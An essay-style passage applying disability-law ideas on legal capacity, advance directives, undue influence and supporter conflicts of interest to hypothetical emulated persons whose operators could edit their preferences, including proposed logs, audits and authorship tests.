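The man made the decision while his mind was clear, and he chose to give up that clarity. There were good reasons to trust his decision. He knew both states from experience, he stood to gain the use of his body, and the doctors did not profit from his mania. They could also switch the stimulation off again and ask whether he regretted his choice. However, the doctors used a competence test to determine in which state his decision would count, and on the Committee's view he had full legal capacity while manic as well. If he had demanded to leave the ward the next morning, Article 12 as the Committee reads it would not have required the staff to prefer his earlier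 decision.

The problem also arises for patients who are competent in both states. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine a woman called Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low, and she chooses a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a riskier one that might remove it. She passes the legal test of mental capacity both times. Meier and D'Sa suggest that doctors offer such patients the chance to decide in both states, and list five ways to proceed if the answers differ. The doctor could:

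- follow the wish the patient has when the device is in its usual state;
- follow the latest decision;
- follow the earliest decision;
- record the patient's reasons in one state, read them back in the other, and ask again;
- redesign the treatments on offer until the patient makes the same choice in both states.

The paper on Ruth's case does not choose between what she wants with her stimulator on and what she wants with it off, because that would require a disputed theory of what makes a self authentic. It adds that no neutral Ruth could compare the two, since the stimulator is always either on or off. Current law favors the latest decision, because a competent patient may always change her mind. This default is sensible for Ruth but would be dangerous for an emulated person, because an operator could edit the person and then obtain a new decision.

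### Thirty hours or eighty

Suppose an emulated woman called Lena keeps the books for her operator's clients. Given a free choice, she would work 30 hours a week. She is awake for 112, which leaves her 82 for painting, her sister and everything else. The operator charges clients $40 an hour for her time and proposes to edit her so that she would gladly work 80 hours. The edit would earn the operator another $2,000 a week and leave Lena with 32 free hours, and she would not miss the 50 she had lost.

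The law could apply one of four rules:

1. *Ask before:* the operator may make an edit if Lena agrees to it beforehand.
2. *Ask after:* the operator may make an edit if she approves of it once she has it.
3. *Require both:* she must agree beforehand and approve afterward.
4. *Require an acceptable history:* her new preference must have come about in a way that respects her as the author of her own values.

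The table applies each rule to the 80-hour edit and to some variations.

| Case | Ask before | Ask after | Require both | Acceptable history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lena refuses the 80-hour edit. | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| She agrees to it because the operator threatens to slow her down. | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| She agrees to ten small edits that add up to the same thing. | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids, if it takes the ten together |
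| She asks for an edit to end her fear of phone calls, and likes the result. | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| She asks for that edit and dislikes the result. | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| The operator made the 80-hour edit by force, and she refuses to let anyone undo it. | Forbids undoing it | Permits undoing it | Forbids undoing it | Unclear |

If the operator only had to ask Lena after an edit, it could make the one she refused, and almost any other. An operator that could make her glad to work 80 hours could also make her glad to work 10, or all 112. Each edit would produce its own approval, so her approval wouldn't show whether the edit was good.

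Suppose 100 ordinary changes are made to people's working lives, 50 of them good for the people concerned and 50 bad. If people approve of 45 of the good changes and 15 of the bad ones, then 45 of the 60 approved changes are good, so approval raises the chance that a change is good from 50% to 75%. Now suppose there are 100 edits, again half of them good, and each edit also makes the person content with the result. People approve of all 100, so the chance that an approved edit is good is still 50%. A complaint would be much more informative, because if Lena objected to an edit that was supposed to make her like it, something would probably have gone badly wrong.

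Even if Lena were better off working 80 hours, her approval would come too late to count as permission. A surgeon who operates on a patient after she has refused wrongs her, even if she is grateful when she wakes up. Lena's operator would be in a worse position than the surgeon, because the operator would also have produced her approval.

Asking for consent before each edit is the natural rule for someone with full legal capacity, and it protects Lena's refusal. But a series of small edits can get around it. Suppose she would accept any edit that raised her preferred work week by no more than five hours. She agrees to go from preferring 30 hours to preferring 35, then from 35 to 40, and after ten edits she prefers 80. She consented to every step, although before the first edit she would have refused the last one. The rule can also keep a wrongful edit in place. If the operator had already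 forced the 80-hour preference on her, restoring her old preference would be another edit, and the edited Lena would refuse it.

Lena also could not fully judge a large edit in advance, because it would change both what she knows and what she values. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014) about choices such as having a first child. Adults are allowed to make such choices anyway, and Lena should be too, but her agreement to a large edit would be weaker evidence that it was good for her than her agreement to, say, a pay rise.

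Requiring both answers catches edits that misfire. It would mean a trial period, because Lena cannot give the second answer until the operator has made the edit. But it adds no protection against a successful edit of the kind her operator has in mind, because that edit would guarantee the second yes. Meier and D'Sa's idea of redesigning the options until both states agree has a similar problem. If the unedited Lena would put up with anything from 25 to 35 hours, and the edited one with anything from 35 to 90, both would accept 35. But the operator decided where the edited range began, so it would have gained five hours a week by editing her.

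### Where a preference comes from

The fourth rule draws on a long philosophical debate about whether a preference's origin affects its authority. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk to fit what is available. Elster thought such preferences were a poor guide to what would be good for people, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them. He contrasted them with deliberate character planning, as when someone trains herself to want less. Lena's request to lose her fear of phone calls resembles character planning. The 80-hour edit doesn't closely resemble either, because the operator would make the adjustment, rather than her own mind adapting to hardship, even unconsciously.

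Disabled people have reason to dislike talk of adaptive preferences, because when they say they are happy with their lives, others often assume they have merely lowered their expectations. *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (Barnes 2009) argues that the concept does not justify dismissing what they say. A rule about edits should therefore require evidence of a particular intervention, not just that an emulated person wants something her supporter finds hard to understand, such as a life spent entirely on chess.

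Other philosophers make autonomy itself depend on a person's history. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also have been able to reflect on it without distortion. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), gave an example much like Lena's. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over her life. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed, so their dean has Beth brainwashed to give her values just like Ann's. The two women may now be equally devoted to philosophy and equally happy about it, but Mele holds that Beth is not autonomous in the way Ann is, because the new values bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. He makes an exception for changes a person arranges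 for herself.

Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, held that what matters is whether a person identifies with her desires now, not how she came to have them. This has some appeal, since nobody chooses her upbringing. If a strict father made someone love hard work, we usually still consider her career her own. A rule that judged preferences by their origins and disqualified every one with an outside cause would leave very few.

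But the historical view handles an adult's edit more easily than a child's upbringing, because Lena was already an adult who could refuse the edit, and she did, whereas no earlier adult existed to object to the strict father's lessons. Christman's test often requires imagining whether the person would have resisted, but a court could look up Lena's answer. If there were a series of edits, the court should use the answer she gave before the first one, so that the operator could not get around her refusal by making ten small edits instead of one large one. If she gradually came to enjoy longer hours without any edit, the court should use her new preference, because that would be an ordinary change of mind.

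In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a harder case, minds built to be content with serving, such as a conscious probe designed to want to fly into the sun for science. The probe never had other values for its designers to override, so nobody could have asked it beforehand what it wanted. Schwitzgebel and Garza still think it wrong to make such a mind, because a being with a human's moral status should have a proper sense of its own worth and be free to explore values other than those its makers selfishly give it. An operator could try to put Lena in the probe's position by editing the scan before first running it. But the biological person had wishes before the scan, and a court could treat those as the answer Lena would have given.

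The two ideas from Schwitzgebel and Garza also help with edits that a person seems to accept freely. If the edited Lena could not imagine refusing a request from the operator, or could not become interested in anything but bookkeeping, the edit would have removed her ability to reconsider it. A law might reasonably forbid such edits even with her agreement, provided that it forbade them for everyone. Taking that choice away from her is awkward for a model based on choice, but most legal systems similarly refuse to enforce a contract in which a person sells herself into slavery.

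If the operator has already made the 80-hour edit by force, the historical rule implies that Lena's new enthusiasm does not permit the operator to use her for 80 hours. That does not entitle a court to edit her back. She is now the only Lena running, she has legal capacity whatever the source of her wishes, and a second forced edit would repeat the first wrong. The remedy should fall on the operator. A court could refuse to enforce the 80-hour contract, take away the profit, and pay for independent advice to Lena about whether to restore her old preferences. If she decided not to restore them, she could keep books for somebody else in the extra hours, and the operator would have gained nothing from the edit.

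A reasonable rule for edits in general would require Lena to agree beforehand, without pressure and after independent advice, and give her a right to have the edit reversed if she disliked it. Her approval afterward would not count. This rule goes beyond Article 12, though it is close in spirit to Skowron's reading.

### Writing wishes down in advance

All of these rules depend on a reliable record of what Lena wanted before the edit. She could leave one in an advance directive, like those that psychiatric patients write to plan for a crisis. Scholten and colleagues found that none of 402 directives in American, British and Indian studies refused all psychiatric treatment. In a survey of 1,011 patients in five US cities, at least two thirds in each city were interested in having a directive, but no more than 13% had written one. In an American trial with 469 people, 61% of those who had help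 completed a directive, compared with 3% of the rest.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of these directives at seven mental health facilities in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been hospitalized against their will within the previous year. About half received a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental distress whose job is to support others. The form covered future treatment, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. The control group received usual care and could write a directive without a peer worker.

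In the peer-worker group, 107 of 196 people completed a directive, compared with 14 of 198 in the control group. Over the following year, 27.0% of the peer-worker group had at least one compulsory admission, against 39.9% of the control group. The shares admitted to a psychiatric hospital at all were much closer, at 35.7% and 39.9%, so the program seems to have affected how people were admitted more than whether they were. The peer-worker group also reported fewer symptoms, a greater sense of empowerment and better recovery. Quality of life and relationships with clinicians did not differ significantly. About a third of the participants missed the final interview, so these reports are less certain than the admission figures, which covered everyone.

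The directives themselves probably explain only part of the benefit. At the control group's rate of compulsory admission, about 25 more people in the peer-worker group would have been hospitalized against their will. But only 29 people in that group used their directive in a crisis, and clinicians complied with 22 of those directives. Even if all 22 had prevented a compulsory admission, they would not account for the whole difference. Talking to a peer worker, or thinking ahead about a crisis, may have helped too. That is encouraging for emulated persons, who could help each other write directives. But the French hospitals did not make money from overriding a patient's wishes, so the trial can't show how well a directive would protect its writer from a party that did.

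Scholten and colleagues argue that on the Committee's reading of Article 12, a clear present refusal must revoke the directive. The young man who shouted about poison would then have canceled his instructions at the moment he wrote them for. The Committee answers that the writer can specify when the directive takes effect. Flynn suggests triggers such as particular behavior, admission to a hospital, or the agreement of several named supporters that the person is in crisis. She would also allow a Ulysses clause, by which a person makes her directive binding even if she later objects. King's College London's *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* explains that the name comes from Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would be unable to resist the sirens' song. Scholten and colleagues doubt that the Committee can explain why a firm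 present refusal should not revoke the clause, and they cite research in which patients preferred clauses that apply only when they have lost mental capacity.

An emulated person could avoid part of this dispute by making an edit the trigger. Lena might write that if anyone changes her wishes about work without her supporter's knowledge, then for the next year no contract for more than 35 hours a week will bind her, whatever she says at the time. Nobody would need to assess her mental capacity to apply this clause. She could still change her mind in the ordinary way, because only an edit would trigger it. Someone would still have to establish that an edit had taken place, which may be difficult if the operator has hidden it.

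However, she would know less about what she was planning for than most psychiatric patients do. Gergel and Owen (2015) describe a man who wants a self-binding directive because he knows from earlier episodes how his illness harms him. Lena may never have experienced an edit. Her directive should therefore be narrow and expire after a fixed time unless she renews it. She should write the first one before the scan, when she can still refuse to go ahead, and leave it with someone other than the operator.

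### Asking a snapshot

A snapshot from before the edit contains everything that made up the earlier Lena, so it seems like better evidence than any document, but it is a file of connections and settings until somebody runs it. An engineer might learn something from the file, but probably not whether she would give up her evenings for a higher salary.

Running the snapshot would let a court ask her. It would also create another person, with Lena's memories only up to the day of the snapshot. Someone would have to tell her that another woman has her job, her savings and her sister. If the court deleted her after a two-hour interview, it would end a life to obtain testimony. Pausing her indefinitely would be little better. Lena could consent in her directive to someone starting the snapshot, but the second woman would have her own legal capacity once she was awake, and Lena's consent could not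 oblige her to accept deletion. So no court should start a snapshot unless somebody has already guaranteed to keep the new person running for as long as she wants.

Even then, she should serve only as a witness. She could say with authority what Lena wanted on the day of the snapshot, but she could not decide for the edited Lena, who has lived through things she has not. She might also have interests of her own, such as getting her job back. An old snapshot would be weaker evidence than a recent one, because Lena might have changed her mind since then for ordinary reasons. The court would also need to prevent anyone from starting the same snapshot twenty times, phrasing the question differently each time, and submitting the most convenient answer.

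Researchers have proposed software that uses data about an individual patient to predict which treatment he would want when he can no longer say. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* favors predicting the choice that best fits the patient's values over the one he would actually have made, so that a morbid fear of needles would not rule out a drug he otherwise had every reason to accept. A running snapshot would instead give the actual choice, influenced by any fears. A predictor trained on Lena's letters could be designed to predict what fits her values, and presumably would not be a second Lena. But on matters the letters didn't cover, its prediction would be a guess, and whoever chose the letters could influence it.

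Recording her wishes at the time of each snapshot would be simpler and safer. Lena could spend an hour telling her supporter how much she wants to work, which edits she would accept and why, and leave the recording with the supporter. The supporter could then play her reasons back to her, as Meier and D'Sa suggest doing for patients, without waking anyone. They warn that patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, and an edited Lena might listen to herself describe her evenings with her sister and feel nothing. She might also recognize something she wanted back. An engineer could then use the snapshot as a pattern to restore the old preference while leaving her later memories alone, if the technology allowed it and she agreed.

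## Keeping the operator's influence out of the decision

A recording in which Lena explains how much she wants to work is good evidence only if the operator was not already influencing her when she made it. Relatives, carers and institutions have long posed a similar problem in disability law. The main response is Article 12(4), which requires safeguards against people who use their position to get the decision they want.

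### What paragraph 4 requires

The paragraph covers all measures relating to the exercise of legal capacity, such as a support agreement or a court order. The table follows the order of the treaty's text and gives, for each requirement, an ordinary example and a difficulty that an operator would create.

| Requirement | Ordinary example | Difficulty with an operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respect the person's rights, will and preferences | A sister who helps with money books the holiday the person chose, though she would have repaired the boiler. | It could change the preferences and then respect them. |
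| No conflict of interest | The owner of a care home does not advise a resident on whether to move out. | It gains or loses money from most decisions about her work, speed and running time. |
| No undue influence | A nephew does not threaten to stop visiting unless his aunt signs. | It could get the signature without a threat. |
| Proportional and tailored to her circumstances | Someone who struggles only with bills gets help only with bills. | It can reach her whole mind even if she needs help with nothing. |
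| The shortest time possible | A court order ends when a stroke patient recovers. | She needs an operator for as long as she lives. |
| Regular review by a competent, independent and impartial authority or court | A judge looks at the arrangement again after three years. | An edit might take a second, and the judge would depend on the operator's records. |

The paragraph ends by requiring safeguards to be proportional to how far a measure affects the person's rights and interests. The power to edit someone affects her about as much as anything could, so it needs the strictest safeguards. In General Comment No. 1, however, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities warns that support systems should not over-regulate disabled people's lives and that supporters must respect their privacy. Checks should therefore fall on the operator wherever possible, so that Lena does not have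 to sit through weekly interviews because somebody else might have edited her.

Paragraph 4 covers measures relating to legal capacity, and running a computer is not obviously one of them, so a legislature that borrowed the paragraph would need to state that it applies to operators.

### Influence that leaves no sign

General Comment No. 1 identifies undue influence by "signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation" between a supporter and the person supported. Outsiders can often notice such signs. Suppose an elderly man comes to a bank with his nephew to withdraw $9,000. The man glances at his nephew before answering each question, and when the clerk takes him aside, he says his nephew will stop bringing groceries if he doesn't withdraw the money.

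Suppose an hour before Lena discusses a new contract with her supporter, the operator raises her trust in its manager and dulls her interest in painting. She is relaxed at the meeting. Nobody has threatened her, and everything the manager told her is true. The edit is manipulation, but it took place before the conversation, so the supporter sees a calm woman who gives reasons for what she wants. The operator could also lift her mood for the twenty minutes in which she signs and then restore the old setting. An engineer who examined her the next day might find nothing unusual.

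English courts can find undue influence without such signs. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given her property to a religious sisterhood she had joined. Its rules required poverty and forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal did not find that the superior had pressed her for the money, but held that she could have recovered what was left of it if she had acted promptly. She lost because she had waited about six years after leaving. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords restated the rule that a court may infer undue influence when one person places trust in another and then enters a transaction with them that calls for explanation, unless the other party produces evidence to the contrary. Evidence that the person received independent advice often helps to rebut the inference.

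A rule like this suits Lena better than the Committee's definition, because it depends on who had power over her and who gained. But independent advice would be weaker evidence in her case, because an edit could determine how she responded to it.

### Who may not be a supporter

Most support laws also try to prevent undue influence by excluding people with an obvious conflict of interest. The exclusions differ among British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996), Delaware's *Supported Decision-Making Act*, section 11 of Ireland's 2015 Act, and, in Australia, the Victorian Government's *Supportive attorney appointment form long version* (2025). The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organization run by autistic people, proposed a longer list of exclusions for health care decisions in its *Supported Decisionmaking Model Legislature* (2014).

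| Text | Who may not be a supporter | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia, section 5 | Anyone who provides the adult's personal care or health care for pay; any employee of a facility where the adult lives and receives care | The adult's child, parent or spouse |
| Delaware, section 9406A(b) | The adult's employer or employee; anyone who directly provides paid support services; anyone under a court order not to contact the adult | Immediate family, but not for the court order; paid supporters |
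| Ireland, section 11(1)(f) | The owner or registered provider of the residential center or mental health facility where the person lives; anyone who lives with or works for that owner | Spouse, civil partner, cohabitant, parent, child or sibling |
| Victoria, official form | The person's care worker, health provider or accommodation provider | None listed |
| ASAN's model law | Among others, anyone who owes the adult money, claims her property or has a financial interest in a lawsuit affecting her; paid carers and their immediate family | Some, for paid carers |

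The New York State Senate's *Eligibility and resignation of supporters* is less strict. It allows a service provider's employee to be a supporter, but both the employee and the provider must follow conflict-of-interest regulations.

Lena's operator would fall under almost every exclusion in the table. It houses her, employs her, keeps her alive and probably owes her wages. A legislature could exclude it in one sentence, which should also cover its staff, its contractors and any emulated person who runs on its machines.

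The exceptions for relatives are harder to copy. Many disabled people get their daily care from a parent whom the state pays, and a strict rule would leave some of them without a supporter. Under British Columbia's Act, a representative does not have a conflict of interest merely because they may inherit from the adult. But if Lena's sister took a job with the operator, or ran on its hardware at a discount, the operator could put pressure on Lena through her. Lena should have someone else for edits and for contracts with the operator, though her sister could still help with other matters.

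Even a strict exclusion only bars the operator from the formal role of supporter. A care home owner who cannot be a resident's supporter still decides when the doors are locked and who may use the telephone.

### When the institution's director is the guardian

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with an extreme case in *Stanev v. Bulgaria* (2012). In 2000 a court in Ruse had declared Rusi Stanev, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, partly incapable. A council official became his guardian in 2002 and, without meeting him, arranged a place for him in a social care home near the mountain village of Pastra, about 400 kilometers away. An ambulance took him there that December. Nobody had asked him whether he wanted to go or told him why he was going or for how long.

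In 2005 the local council made the director of the home where Stanev lived his guardian, so the person who ran the home also had the legal power to seek his release from it. The home kept 80% of his disability pension to pay for his board and held his identity papers. He needed the director's permission to leave the village. When he did not return from leave in 2006, the police in Ruse found him and staff from the home collected him.

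Stanev could not himself ask a court to restore his legal capacity. His lawyer asked the public prosecutor and the mayor to apply on his behalf, and both refused. Stanev said the director also refused.

The Court found that Bulgaria had unlawfully deprived him of his liberty, kept him in degrading conditions and denied him access to a court, and awarded him €15,000. It held that a person in his position must in principle be able to apply directly to a court to have his capacity restored. It found the deprivation of liberty unlawful mainly because the first guardian had placed him in the home without the consent that Bulgarian law required, and because there was no recent medical assessment. The director's conflict of interest was not a basis for the judgment, but the facts show that a formal remedy offers little protection when the person who can use it benefits from the situation it would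 end.

An exclusion like Ireland's would have kept the director from becoming Stanev's chosen supporter, but the director would still have held Stanev's identity papers. A right of direct access to a court would also help an emulated person, if she could send the application. Stanev at least had a lawyer who could write to officials for him. Lena's operator could stop her message or remove the dissatisfaction that led her to write it.

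### Who was typing

Rules on conflicts of interest rest on the idea that a helper who gains nothing from a decision will leave it to the person. Facilitated communication, a method that spread through American schools and care homes in the early 1990s, is strong evidence against relying on that idea. A helper called a facilitator held or steadied the hand or arm of a disabled person at a keyboard, often an autistic person who spoke little or not at all. People who had never seemed able to read began typing fluent sentences, and some typed accusations of sexual abuse against their parents. Most facilitators were teachers, care staff or relatives who sincerely believed they were not choosing the words.

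Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested 12 autistic people and nine facilitators at a center in New York State. The 12 were the people there who had seemed to communicate best by this method. The researchers showed them pictures of familiar objects and asked them to type what they saw, under three conditions:

1. The facilitator helped but could not see the picture.
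2. The person typed without help.
3. The facilitator helped, and each of them saw a picture that the other could not see. Sometimes the two pictures were the same and sometimes they were different.

If both people see a cup and the typed word is "cup", either of them could have written it. If the disabled person sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, "key" suggests that the disabled person wrote the word, and "cup" suggests that the facilitator did. None of the 12 disabled people tested correctly named a picture with help when the facilitator had not seen it. When both people were shown pictures, the answers were correct only if the pictures were the same. If the pictures differed, the typed word was often the name of the facilitator's picture.

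Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, helped a girl type messages that accused members of the girl's family of sexual abuse. Howard Shane, a specialist in communication disorders, showed the two of them different pictures, and the typed answers named what Boynton had seen. Boynton discovered that she had been writing the messages herself. She gave up the method and later described the experience in *Facilitated Communication—What Harm It Can Do* (2012).

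Defenders of facilitated communication argued that tests made people anxious and broke the trust the method depended on. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) reported that, after weeks of practice with the test, some of 43 students could pass on words their facilitators had not seen. Critics replied that the study's controls were too loose. In a 2014 systematic review of the research on authorship, Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues concluded that the facilitators had written the messages.

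People can supply someone else's answers without knowing it, even when no disability is involved. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked students to rest their fingers on a partner's and press the key for "yes" or "no" when they felt the partner start to move. The partner was working with the researchers and did not hear the questions. The students still answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance, and attributed the answers partly to the partner.

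Most supporters do not touch the person's hand, so these experiments do not show that supporters in general make people's decisions. They do show that a supporter's sincerity does not prevent this, since no rule on conflicts of interest would have excluded Boynton. They also complicate the Committee's rule that an unusual way of communicating is no barrier to support, because requiring proof of authorship could create a new test that disabled people might fail. The solution is probably to test the method rather than the person. If the method fails, the person keeps her legal capacity and is entitled to a better way of communicating.

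### Shaping the choices on offer

A supporter can also influence a decision by choosing what to mention. In *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, Kohn (2021) points out that supporters' own values affect which facts they consider relevant and which options seem realistic to them, even if they don't want to influence anyone.

Demic, van den Breemer and colleagues (2024), in *Care and choice architecture*, interviewed 11 Norwegian parents and sisters of adults with intellectual disabilities who lived in municipal housing. They describe the relatives as choice architects, a term from economics for people who organize the setting in which others choose. One mother's daughter disliked suggestions but often asked her mother's opinion when she faced a choice. The mother would say what she herself might pick and why, and the daughter could then decide. A father said his daughter seemed happy at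 a day center where she made Christmas presents all year, but he disliked this and tried to offer her other things to do.

Relatives often used this influence to widen the person's choices. One sister, who was also her brother's financial guardian, accepted that he often paid 600 kroner for a haircut instead of 300, because the more expensive barber treated him with respect. But relatives also limited how much people could spend. The researchers interviewed only the relatives, so the study cannot show how much the mother influenced her daughter's decision, or whether the brother felt free.

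Some cases may have no clear answer. *Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy* (Peterson, Karlawish and Largent, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient, Jane, who has moderate symptoms of dementia and must decide whether to take a new drug. She talks it over for a week with her husband John and their daughter. At the next appointment, the doctor asks what she wants. Jane glances nervously at John, who nods and mouths that it's OK, and she says that they have decided together to decline. A clerk trained to look for signs of undue influence might worry about that glance. Peterson and colleagues see a decision that several people made over time, which does not fit the usual picture of one patient consenting at one moment.

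John's influence seems acceptable partly because Jane could answer him. If he told her the drug might cause bleeding in her brain, she could ask the doctor whether that was true, or decide she didn't mind the risk. Lena cannot answer an edit in this way. That difference is a workable way to distinguish support from interference, although a person can also give in to someone who keeps pressing her.

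### The dispute over legal status for supporters

Kohn mainly criticizes how American states have written support into law. By March 2021, ten states and the District of Columbia recognized formal support agreements. She argues that these laws give disabled people little they did not already have, since anyone may ask a friend for advice, but give supporters new powers and the banks and doctors who deal with them new protection.

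In Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, supporters can enforce a person's decision without involving the person. Delaware's section 9407A provides that the principal "or supporter" may do so. Kohn imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps raising the subject. After a quarrel, the person says he doesn't want to see the friend again. The supporter blocks the friend's number and never mentions it again. The person might have made up with the friend in a week, but nothing prompts him to reconsider.

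She also thinks the laws discourage outsiders from stepping in. Third parties who rely on an agreement in good faith usually can't be sued, and in some states they must accept what the supporter tells them. A dishonest supporter could keep using the agreement after the person had ended it. Ending it can also be difficult. Alaska requires two witnesses or a notary. Delaware forbids supporters from exerting undue influence, but someone who needs help with decisions may not recognize the influence or be able to report it.

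A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, found the criticism compelling. Peterson and colleagues accept part of it, agreeing that there is too little evidence that formal legal agreements benefit the people who sign them. But they defend explicit agreements, whether or not the law recognizes them. Like a promise, such an agreement sets out what each person expects and gives the supporter a reason to keep to it. They also concede that well-meaning supporters can become overbearing.

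New York's law, passed in 2022, answers some of the objections. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Mental Hygiene Law Section 82.04*, an agreement has its full legal effect only if the parties have received consultation and education and a facilitator has signed it. This facilitator helps people draw up the agreement and has nothing to do with facilitated typing. Public.Law's *N.Y. Mental Hygiene Law Section 82.05* requires supporters to respect decisions they disagree with. Training probably helps supporters like John more than it stops dishonest ones.

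Kohn would prefer to bar courts from imposing guardianship on people who can decide with help, make it easier to share information with helpers, and fund public support services instead of giving supporters legal status. That would be too little for an emulated person, whose supporter may need to go to court while she is paused. But Kohn's objection to legal status is a good reason to keep the supporter's power narrow and to let the emulated person cancel it with a single message.

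Her story about the friend also suggests a rule for operators. An operator could ask Lena every morning whether she wants the 80-hour edit until she is tired enough to agree. Lena's refusal should therefore stand for a fixed period, perhaps a year, during which only she could raise the subject again. The operator also should not have the immunity that American laws give to third parties, because it may have caused the decision it claims to have relied on.

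### Logs and outside audits

Excluding the operator as a supporter keeps it from advising Lena, but it could still edit her. To prevent that, someone outside the operator needs to know what it has done to her.

British Columbia requires representatives to keep accounts and other records, and to show them on request to the adult, a monitor or a public official. A regulation adds that representatives with authority over care must normally keep a copy of any record the adult has made of her wishes and values. An operator could similarly record the time of every edit, the parts of the model it changed, the person who ordered it and Lena's written agreement.

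To prevent the operator from rewriting this log later, the law could require a technique that software engineers already use. A program computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next entry. If someone changed an old entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one recorded in the next. The operator also signs each entry with a digital key and immediately sends a copy to Lena's supporter. If the operator later deleted the entry for last Tuesday's edit, the supporter's copy would reveal the deletion.

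Such a log proves that nobody has altered the entries, but not that the operator entered everything. Comparing two snapshots of Lena's brain model would not show whether the operator left something out, because the model changes all the time as she learns and remembers. An auditor needs to tell these changes from changes that somebody made to the model.

One way would be to recalculate the model's behavior. Each simulated neuron follows fixed equations, so its next state depends on its present state, its incoming signals, and any random numbers the model uses. If the auditor had a record of these, it could work out the correct next state. Recalculating all of Lena would mean running a second Lena, which would raise all the objections to starting a snapshot. But the auditor could check small patches of a few thousand neurons, which would presumably not be conscious by themselves. The operator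 would have to send fingerprints of the complete record before the auditor chose the patches at random, so that the operator could not alter the records of patches it knew would be checked.

Suppose the auditor checks 1% of the patches. The chance of catching an edit would be 1% if it altered a single patch, but about 99.3% if it altered 500 (1 − 0.99^500). Large edits would therefore be much easier to catch, and a change to someone's attitude to work would probably be large. The records would need an enormous amount of storage, though the operator could delete most of them after each check.

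British Columbia's rules for monitors are a good model for the auditor's legal position. A monitor checks whether a representative is doing their duty and may visit and speak with the adult at any reasonable time. Nobody with custody or control of the adult may hinder the visit. If the monitor resigns or dies, the representative's authority is normally suspended until there is a new monitor or a court decides that none is needed. Under a similar rule, an operator whose auditor had left would lose the right to make any edits but would still have to keep Lena running. The operator should pay for the audit through a public fund, so that it cannot choose an auditor who wants to keep its business.

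The auditor could also look for patterns across many people without reading anyone's mind. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 emulated workers and takes half of them offline for maintenance in the week before their contracts come up for renewal. If 450 of those 500 renew, compared with 350 of the other 500, the operator should be asked to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent. For example, the operator may tend to maintain its most contented workers first. The auditor could rule out that explanation by setting the maintenance dates by lottery.

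### An authorship test for emulated persons

The tests of facilitated communication worked because the facilitator could not see the picture shown to the disabled person. Lena's supporter cannot read her mind, so an auditor could test the supporter in much the same way, by giving the two of them different information about a choice and checking whose information the answer reflected.

The operator is harder to test because if Lena learned something on the operator's machine, the operator could read it in her memory and adjust its steering to match. She would have to take the test on an independent machine, where the operator could not steer her while she answered.

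A better test would compare Lena's answers in the two places. The auditor could prepare ten pairs of closely equivalent questions about work, such as how many extra hours she would accept for $200, and ask her one question from each pair on the operator's machine and the other on the independent one. A coin toss would decide which she answered first. If the location made no difference and there were no ties, the chance that she would offer more hours on the operator's machine in all ten pairs would be 1 in 1,024. A consistent difference would suggest that something on the operator's machine was influencing her. It might only be ordinary fear of the operator, which would also count as undue influence.

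This test could detect an operator lifting Lena's mood for twenty minutes while she signs, but not a lasting edit to her values, because she would take the new values with her to the independent machine and give the same answers there. Researchers testing facilitated communication also knew which picture the person had seen, so they could tell whether an answer was correct, but nobody knows in advance what Lena ought to want.

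### If the operator can hide its edits

The table shows what would remain of each safeguard if an operator could hide an edit from the methods described so far.

| Safeguard | What it would still do | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluding the operator as supporter | Keep biased advice away from her | The supporter would hear preferences that the operator had already changed |
| Signed log | Hold the operator to the edits it admitted | Every edit it left out |
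| Checks on patches | Catch changes that break the model's equations | Faked experiences that reach her through her senses; an edited copy that runs in secret |
| Comparing two machines | Catch steering that stops when she leaves | Lasting edits |
| Comparing many people | Catch edits timed around particular events | Edits that the operator gives to everyone |

The faked experiences matter most because they need no edit. If an operator showed Lena a false message in which her sister told her to work harder, every neuron would respond as its equations required. A record of everything that reached her senses would help, but someone would have to read her mail to tell false messages from real ones. The secret copy is a risk because the operator could keep a perfect record of one Lena and send her to every meeting with the supporter, while an edited Lena did the work.

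Preventing edits would be more reliable than detecting them. The machine could block any change to Lena unless both the operator and an outside keyholder of her choice had approved it, but this would protect her only to the extent that the keyholder controlled the hardware.

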